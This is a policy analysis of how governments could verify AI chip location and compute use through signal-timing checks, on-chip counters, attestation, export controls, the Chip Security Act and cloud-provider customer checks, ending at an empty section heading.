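A chip that can sign messages can also give evidence of where it is. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server sends a chip a challenge and gets the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

(10 ms × 200 km per ms) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. Signals in fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. The chip's owner can make it appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear nearer, because physics limits how fast the signal travels. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is about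 2,000 km away. A strict verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, in case the owner had a faster link than fibre. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

The method gives only a rough position. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that it would identify the country, which is far more than American export officials know now. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the main security problem is protecting the chip's private key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

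Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared signal timing with other ways to locate exported chips, including inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software and satellite positioning. One of them told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only signal timing and in-person inspections met their four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

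Location checks are cheap by industry standards. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. A million dollars would buy about 15 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators at the market prices Matsuoka gives.

### Counting operations

Legal thresholds measure how much computing is done, which location checks don't show. If 10,000 chips each counted 10<sup>21</sup> operations during a training run, the total would be 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator could compare this total with the developer's own figure.

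A chip's operation counter has to record which job each operation belonged to as well as the total, because the same 10<sup>25</sup> operations could come from one training run, from many small ones or from answering users' questions. Two chips may also repeat the same calculation, and the regulator would then need a rule on whether to count it twice.

The cheapest approach would be to adapt the counters that Nvidia's H100 already has for operations, data transfers and power. But these counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes this approach as the weakest design against a dishonest owner.

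James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and needs a signed licence to refill it. When the allowance runs out, the block disables its part of the chip, so this design enforces a limit as well as measuring use. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most

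10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of them. *Hardware-Level Governance* suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even if they needed four times as many, though, the blocks would use only 2% of the transistors, so the space they take up is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Engineers could put a second processor next to the accelerator instead of building the counter into it. In the proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, this "guarantee processor" would handle everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It could count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the developer had declared, or restrict which other chips the accelerator could connect to. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect the processor. If someone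 broke in, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

One enclosure is easier to defend than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but a single flaw could defeat it. No one has published figures on how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

Google already uses a simpler kind of tamper response. It keeps some servers in locked racks with sensors. If a rack's door alarm goes off and someone opens a machine inside, software can wipe sensitive data and disconnect the rack from the network. This protects Google's data from an intruder, whereas a FlexHEG would have to withstand the owner of the building, who can work on it undisturbed for months.

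FlexHEG is especially relevant to integrated developers because the guarantee processor doesn't have to come from the company that designed the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) groups FlexHEG with devices outside the chip, which both sides of an agreement could vet and then attach to existing hardware. The strongest versions would need changes to the hardware around the chip. A developer would then have to share details of its accelerator, but others would not have to trust it to build the monitor.

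### What exists now, and how long the rest would take

Attestation is already common in commercial hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple have many of the features that monitoring would need. Nvidia puts keys into the H100 during manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature before starting. Google also lists its custom accelerators, TPUs, among the chips whose firmware it checks with Caliptra, a root of trust inside the processor.

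Location checks are nearly ready for use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* describes monitoring software that Nvidia's customers can choose to install. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) includes location checks among the measures that governments could introduce in about a year.

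| Mechanism | In products now? | Readiness, according to *Hardware-Level Governance* | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | Yes | Near-term using commercial features; needs research to withstand states | Already in use |
| Location by signal timing | Demonstrated on H100s | Near-term in software | About one year |
| Counting of operations | Only counters that the owner might alter | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of roll-out |
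| FlexHEG | No | Needs research | Under 2 years to design and test one version; several years for high physical security |

The estimate for operation counting in *Hardware-Level Governance* comes from an earlier study and applies to on-chip mechanisms developed by leading chip companies. If the companies started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the feature sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper warns that by then chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to require the feature everywhere. It dates that spread to about 2032 in its pessimistic case and about 2036 in its optimistic one. The FlexHEG estimate of under two years comes from Scher and Thiergart and covers a version for existing chips.

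The roll-out may take less than the estimated four years. If developers keep adding chips as fast as Broadcom's recent TPU shipments suggest, chips with a new feature would soon provide most of a developer's computing capacity. But the older chips would still work, and a developer that wanted to avoid monitoring could use them.

Security is also a problem because, as CNAS points out, commercial features are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance* therefore proposes a more modest standard, similar to the one nuclear inspectors use. Cheating should cost companies more than complying, and a state that tampers with its chips should leave traces an inspector can find.

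### Who holds the keys

Google runs nearly the whole Titan system itself. It keeps the database of genuine chips, issues their digital identities through its own certification authority, signs the firmware, decides which software each machine should run and operates the verifier. This suits Google's purpose of detecting tampering with its machines. But a regulator would want to know whether Google itself was telling the truth, and Google controls almost everything that would make a Titan signature believable.

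An outsider who receives a signed report that an accelerator performed 10<sup>21</sup> operations has to trust that the signature came from a real accelerator. For an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia's certificate provides this assurance, and the AI developer can't issue one. A developer that certifies its own chips could in principle give valid credentials to something other than a real accelerator. Google can't read a Titan chip's secret, which protects well against theft, but an outsider still depends on Google's database to know which public keys belong to real chips.

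The outsider must also trust that the firmware counts correctly. Attestation can show which version of the firmware is running, but if the developer wrote it and keeps the code private, the outsider learns only that the developer approved it. *Hardware-Level Governance* regards signed firmware and a protected start-up process as workable defences against companies that want to avoid reporting rules. These defences stop a customer from changing the vendor's firmware, but the company that signs the firmware can still change it.

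Finally, the list of chips has to be complete. A million accurate reports would be misleading if the developer had another 200,000 chips that it had never registered. Integration is less of a problem here, because the foundry, the memory makers and usually a design partner know roughly how many chips they made or supplied.

Even so, a report signed with the developer's own key is stronger evidence than a number the developer enters on a form. It prevents honest mistakes, and to falsify it, a developer would have to tamper with a system that its own engineers use every day. Several Google administrators have to approve the identity certificates for Titan chips, so fraud involving those certificates would require several people to keep quiet. The report is still weaker evidence than one signed with a key that the developer never controlled.

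The same chip can provide better evidence about one user than about another. Anthropic doesn't control the root of trust in the TPUs it rents in Google's cloud, so a signed report on its use would come from a separate company, whereas a report on Google DeepMind's use of identical TPUs would come from its own parent. The drawback for Anthropic is that a detailed report on its training would pass through a competitor's system. For OpenAI's Jalapeño, the strength of the evidence will depend on whether OpenAI controls the keys or leaves them to Broadcom or Microsoft.

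Two companies can also share the work of verifying a chip. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, uses Intel processors in Google's cloud. Intel's certificate identifies the processor, and an outsider can check a public Google registry to see whether that processor is in one of Google's data centres. Google can't forge Intel's certificate, but the outsider has to trust Google about the processor's location. An integrated developer could similarly have another company certify its accelerators.

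### Standards for many chip designs

In 2024, a government could have covered most of the AI chip market by agreeing a specification with Nvidia. Now at least seven American companies design accelerators for data centres: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. They replace their designs often, and if each company released one new chip a year, a regulator would have to examine seven designs annually, each with its own firmware.

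Differences between chip designs would complicate operation counting most. A standard would have to say how to compare operations in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and someone would have to check that each design followed it. Developers also connect their chips in different ways. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that monitoring features will need to adapt to many kinds of chip and cluster. Location checks should be easier to standardise, because the server needs only a signed reply that arrives promptly, however the chip does arithmetic.

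The task looks more manageable if the regulator starts with the largest fleets. Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs made up more than four-fifths of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, so specifications for those two companies would have covered most of it. The regulator could add other companies as their fleets grew, but in the meantime it would need some check on the smaller fleets, such as inspections, to avoid giving developers a reason to switch to chips the rules didn't cover.

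### What an integrated company can do more easily

As Aguirre pointed out, an integrated developer can add a monitor without persuading a reluctant vendor. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Congressman Bill Foster, Nvidia representatives told him they could build the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act. Nvidia's industry association had publicly called those checks "potentially infeasible".

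Google is the best example of what an integrated company can do. It designed its first Titan chips in 2014 and now checks machines automatically just before assigning them work. Google found that most failed checks came from faulty software updates rather than attacks, so a regulator that treated every failure as a violation would mostly investigate bugs.

Google may also check the location of its chips. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters in 2025 that Google tracked the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security purposes. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Google says in its own publications that it tracks all data-centre equipment by bar code and asset tag, from purchase to destruction. Its attestation system also records where each root of trust sits within a machine. These inventory records don't involve measuring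 how long a signal takes to travel. They make it plausible that Google knows where its TPUs are, but the report that it actively checks their location depends on Reuters' unnamed sources.

A company that designs its own chips may also be able to add such features sooner. OpenAI needed 16 months for its first chip design, which is near the bottom of the range for developing on-chip monitoring. But the company would need a reason to do the work. Google built Titan to protect its own servers and its customers' data. Counting operations for a regulator would bring no such benefit, so a company would probably do it only if it were legally required or rewarded in some way.

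Companies that sell chips may have commercial reasons to build in monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia could use it to enforce its terms of service, since some customers have connected cheap gaming GPUs to train AI. They add that governments might leave more export markets open if monitoring showed where chips were. Access to those markets could also appeal to Google as it sells more TPUs, but not to a developer that keeps all its chips.

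### Open designs and outside audits

A developer can make its own monitoring more credible by letting outsiders examine how it works. Google uses and helps develop two open root-of-trust designs, OpenTitan for its Titan chips and Caliptra for larger processors. Google says it follows the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. If other developers used the same designs, a regulator could examine the shared part once instead of separately for every accelerator. FlexHEG's designers also recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor.

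To confirm that finished chips match the published design, an inspector would have to scan some of them and compare their circuits with the plans. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop a reliable way to do this. They also want thoroughly vetted open designs for the other security features, and want leading chip designers to adopt them. Openness addresses concerns about the specification, and about the firmware if that is public too, but it doesn't remove the need for someone to hold the keys.

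Outside auditors can examine systems that a company doesn't want to publish. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs while keeping users' data private, and Google reports that an external auditor validated the system's design. The audit covered privacy protections at the initial release, and Google could change the system afterwards. An audit of operation counting would need to cover each new version of the firmware, with attestation to show that the chips were running the approved version.

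### Whether a separate vendor is more trustworthy

An independent vendor is useful only if whoever checks its signature trusts the vendor. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* recounts that in July 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of hiding tracking and remote-shutdown features in its chips. Nvidia denied it. China would be unlikely to accept an American vendor's signature as proof of what American developers were doing, and the United States would be just as doubtful of one from Huawei.

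Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for features built into chips. False reports are one danger, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance*, the most serious threat from a state is a hidden weakness introduced during design, manufacturing or packaging, because it would affect every chip in the production run. A foreign government might suspect Nvidia of introducing such a weakness as readily as it would suspect Google.

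In-house chips matter more for domestic regulation than for a treaty between rivals. The American government can inspect Nvidia's records and punish it for lying, so it loses an independent source of information when a developer takes over Nvidia's role. A rival state probably never trusted Nvidia's signature. It would want equipment that both sides had examined, or its own inspectors. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. Inspectors could do this regardless of who designed the chips.

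## Export controls when a firm uses chips it designed

The United States checks some movements of AI chips through its export controls. These apply when a chip crosses a border, regardless of who designed it or whether it was sold. A developer that ships its own accelerators to its own foreign data centre is exporting them, just as Nvidia is when it sells GPUs abroad. A developer that keeps its chips in the United States isn't exporting them, so the government can't use export controls to find out how many it has.

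### Which chips the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, classifies AI chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length therefore stops a designer from changing the result by quoting a speed in another format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data don't count, although vendors often advertise them.

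The strictest controls on data-centre chips start at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Chips below that threshold can also need a licence if they have high performance for their area.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 8 | about 10,400 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13,400 | 4 | 53,600 |

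The Nvidia chip and the two custom accelerators are far above the threshold. The same rule covers all three because TPP depends only on a chip's technical capabilities. Jalapeño therefore remains subject to the controls even if OpenAI doesn't sell it.

### When a shipment needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within one foreign country. None of them has to involve a sale. The rules also cover many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so a shipment directly from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia can need an American licence.

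Whether a firm needs a licence to export chips it designed depends first on the destination. Advanced chips need a licence for a long list of countries that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. On 19 November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. Exports to those five countries generally need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must report the shipment. Britain, Japan and most of Europe are not on the list.

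The second test is who owns the recipient. A company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive the chips in any country, so the rule covers a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia. According to Hogan Lovells, this requirement dates from November 2023. BIS later moved it to another part of the regulations under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

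On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published guidance confirming that it did. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers considered this more a clarification than a new restriction. By then, according to a claim covered by Tom's Hardware, Chinese-owned subsidiaries had already acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The guidance let data centres that had received such chips keep using them until further notice.

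An exporter must find out where a chip is going, who will use it and who ultimately owns that user. Since November it must also consider whether the data centre provides significant computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. American export law treats deliberately ignoring warning signs as a form of knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

### Three ways to use a chip

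Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a cloud company in Malaysia. Nvidia, the server maker and the buyer all have invoices and shipping papers. BIS has a licence application, and the exporter must keep its records for five years.

These records haven't prevented smuggling. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In March, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Each additional company in a chain of sales creates another set of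 records but also another opportunity to divert the chips.

Suppose Google sends 10,000 TPUs to its own data centre in Malaysia. This is an export without a sale, so Google has no customer to investigate and issues no invoice to a buyer. As an American company, it generally needs no licence for Malaysia, but the new rule requires the exporter to report the shipment. Nvidia or a server builder might file that report if the chips were Nvidia GPUs, but Google files it for its own chips unless a contractor, such as its server assembler, is the exporter. Designing chips in-house can therefore remove an independent report that the rule would otherwise produce.

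This loss matters less for export control than it would elsewhere. The government mainly wants to know whether the chips will reach China, and chips that stay with one American company pass through fewer hands. Smuggled in-house chips would also be easier to trace. If Jalapeño chips turned up in Shenzhen, there would be very few possible sources, whereas a smuggled H200 could have come from any of hundreds of buyers. Google would also have to apply for a licence to ship chips to Saudi Arabia, like anyone else, so BIS would learn about the shipment in advance.

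Finally, suppose OpenAI installs 10,000 Jalapeño chips in Texas. No chip has left the country, so OpenAI needs no export licence and files no export report. The chips arrive from Taiwan, so American customs officials receive an import declaration, but nobody reviews how OpenAI will use them. OpenAI also had to send its design files to TSMC. Export law covers technology as well as goods, but sending this technology to Taiwan doesn't require a licence.

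| | Vendor sells abroad | Developer ships its own chips to its own foreign site | Developer uses its own chips at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an export? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a sale to the user? | Yes | No | No |
| Is a licence needed? | Depends on destination and owner | Depends on destination and owner | No |
| Who informs BIS? | The exporter, partly from what the buyer tells it | Usually the developer itself | Nobody |
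| Who else has records? | Buyer, server builder, carrier, customs | Foundry, design partner, carrier, customs | Foundry, design partner, import customs |

If OpenAI bought 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for a building in Texas, Nvidia would have an invoice, but export law wouldn't require it to report the sale to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Using in-house chips instead of Nvidia's in the United States therefore doesn't weaken export controls, though it does eliminate the seller's invoice.

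### Sales to China since January 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Jalapeño's TPP is more than twice the limit, so it does not qualify.

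The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first to qualify. The government announced a 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips when it announced the policy. President Trump had said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, but the law forbids charging fees for export licences. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the money without breaking that law.

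An applicant must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or take up foundry capacity that would have served them, and must confirm that the chips aren't for military use. It must also describe how the Chinese buyer checks its own customers and secures the building, and provide a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The exporter must also stay within a quota. The combined TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received:

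maximum TPP to China = 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States

A company can apply to send China up to half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, while a company that had kept all its chips for itself would have no quota. Amazon's Trainium2 is slow enough to meet the TPP limit, but Amazon mostly rents out its use instead of shipping it to customers, so on a plain reading it would have little or no quota. Chips also had to be commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. BIS wrote these conditions to protect American supply, but they effectively reserve the easier route for chips that are sold to customers.

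The testing requirement is more useful as a precedent for overseeing integrated companies. Before any shipment, an outside laboratory must confirm the chip's total processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its connections to other chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the deal or gain anything from the export except its fee. It can test a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself.

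A test like this could establish the peak rate of a developer's own chip without requiring the laboratory to trust the designer or know anything about its models. The arrangement has the same weakness as a financial audit, because the exporter selects the laboratory and presumably pays it. However, BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

The rule has had little practical effect so far. BIS expected it to add about 100 applications a year. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

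### The Chip Security Act

A licence determines who may receive a chip, but the chip can still be moved afterwards. The Chip Security Act is meant to detect such movement. The version introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. In July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves more room for measures outside the chip.

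The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if America exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. *UNANIMOUS*, by the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Neither account mentions any opposition.

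In June, Huizenga proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which negotiators may have changed since, would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finalise them. After that, any AI chip for data centres would need a "chip security mechanism" when a company exported it, reexported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether the chip had gone illegally to a country under an American arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce had named.

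Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be
- periodic statements from an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips
- location checks by signal timing
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

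Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company. It could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells or ships the chips to provide the necessary information. The text does not direct Commerce to require remote shutdown switches, or physical changes to chips for location checks. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage and its other powers weren't enough to deal with foreign competition, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

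Critics disagree about whether the Act goes too far or not far enough. The chip industry's public doubts about location checks are a weaker argument against the June text, which would also allow audits. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should keep chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American industry. When lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures to the bill, China's government called them a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

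In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, finds the bill too weak and too slow. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections could be predictable, giving a smuggler time to bring chips back or move evidence away. Nuclear inspectors also make random visits. The bill would let Commerce do the same but wouldn't require it to. Better mechanisms could take four years, since Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

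The June text also weakens a reporting requirement in the March version that Rehman quotes. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to include this duty. Without it, BIS might not learn that a chip had failed a location check, and the check would be of little use.

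The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Politico considered his endorsement significant. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval congressional leaders needed to add the Act and two other bills to the defence package. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, which Bloomberg expected the leaders to release within days.

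The better known of the other two bills is the AI Overwatch Act. Mast's committee approved a version in January by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, 2026). It would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Such bills can lose support late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with help from the White House, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

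On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. A vendor can make such monitoring a condition of doing business, but a developer that designs its own chips has no vendor to impose it.

### Whether the Act reaches in-house chips

The Chip Security Act would cover chips that a company keeps for itself, as long as they are abroad. It uses the 2018 law's definitions of export, reexport and transfer, which don't require a sale. It applies to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, which includes a chip like Jalapeño even though nobody markets it. Foundries that only manufacture other companies' designs would be exempt from the requirement to have a mechanism, but a company that designs a chip and exports it would not.

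A company that uses chips it designed could probably comply by periodically stating, based on its own records, that no chips are missing, without an outside inspector or a location check. The Commerce Department would first have to determine that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

This option depends on who controls the chips, not who designed them, so Microsoft could use it for Nvidia GPUs in its Irish data centres as well as for its own Maia chips. Commerce could check Microsoft's statement about the GPUs against Nvidia's sales records, but for Maia it would have to ask TSMC or Microsoft's design partner. The statements seem adequate for detecting theft, because an American cloud company wants to know if someone has stolen its chips. They would be much weaker evidence of how much computing power the company had,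 which it might have a reason to misreport.

The June text of the Act explicitly excludes chips in the United States, both merchant chips and custom accelerators. If Commerce created a register, it would list a developer's chips in Malaysia and Ireland but not those in Texas, so it couldn't be used to check the developer's total capacity or to decide whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold.

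### Chinese companies that design their own chips

Huawei can design an accelerator, have SMIC make it in China and install it in a Chinese data centre without any American company selling or shipping the finished chip. The United States claims authority over some foreign chips made with American technology, but it has no practical way to stop deliveries between Chinese companies. It also receives no records of those deliveries, which helps explain why estimates of Huawei's production vary so widely.

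Export controls on finished chips can keep Nvidia's products from Chinese developers without limiting the chips those developers make for themselves. To limit those chips, the American government has to restrict what Chinese chip designers still need from abroad, mainly access to advanced foundries, manufacturing tools and high-bandwidth memory.

A Chinese company with a good design that can't get enough chips from SMIC could try to order them from TSMC. American rules presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. After the May 2026 guidance, the analyst Chris McGuire complained in Tom's Hardware that the Bureau of Industry and Security had left unclear whether it was enforcing the foundry rule against Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The November rule narrowed the ways a manufacturer can overcome the presumption that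 a chip is restricted.

The third bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier draft would have banned servicing of restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. Factories can't run these tools for long without spare parts and repairs. The bill would be costly for ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

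High-bandwidth memory is another point of control because so few companies make it. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. A Chinese designer can get around this only by stockpiling, smuggling or buying from a domestic manufacturer. The LineShine supercomputer uses Chinese-made memory, which shows that buying domestically is already possible to some extent.

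## Customer checks by cloud providers

A developer that rents 10,000 chips in Texas needs no export licence, but the cloud company that owns the chips knows who is paying and for how many hours. Researchers and the Biden administration wanted to use this knowledge for oversight by having cloud companies carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks do. The companies would establish who each large customer is and, in some versions, what it is doing with the chips. These checks work only if the developer rents from another company, regardless of who designed the chips.

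### The cloud as an intermediary

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal in most detail. Cloud companies would protect AI models from theft, keep records of customers' computing, check customers' declarations against those records, and cut off customers that broke the rules. A regulator could then deal with a few cloud companies, which might contact it only when they suspected a violation. Governments already use private companies in this way, for instance when airlines verify passengers' identities or banks look for illicit payments.

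Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, had earlier explained to the US Commerce Department how a threshold could work:

1. The cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours, as it already does for billing.
2. It sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. By the time the customer reaches the threshold, the company must have established who it is and who ultimately owns it. Otherwise it ends the customer's access.
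4. It reports large training runs to the government if the customer is one that the rules cover.

Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak would need about 69 million hours to reach it. A customer with 48,000 H100s would trigger the first warning after 30 days and the second after 48, and would reach the threshold after 60. At $5 per chip-hour, it would have spent about $350 million by then. Heim and Egan expected fewer than a dozen organisations to train on this scale, so the checks would cost far less than those in banking, which apply to every customer.

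Since then, the largest developers' computing power has grown so much that passing the threshold no longer identifies an individual training run. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under two days, even if they were only answering users' questions. Counting chip-hours can still alert a cloud company to a large new customer, but to identify a training run by a customer like OpenAI, the company would also have to find out what the chips were being used for.

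### What a provider can see without reading the code

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, but they need other information to bill them and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read several providers' privacy policies to find out what cloud companies collect.

| Information | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
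|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it down |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Only by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it down |
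| Code and data | The program, the training data | No | – |

These records give a fair idea of what a large customer is doing. Training a big model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. A company serving a chatbot can spread its chips over several sites, and it sends a steady stream of data to many outside addresses, with demand falling at night. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for days to months, while the power needed for inference varies unpredictably with users' requests.

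Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, and investigate if the records don't match the declaration. But the records can't show which data went into a model or whether the customer ran a required safety test. To prove either without revealing its code, the customer would need to use protected areas on chips, which are still hard to use for large training runs.

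### Telling training from other work

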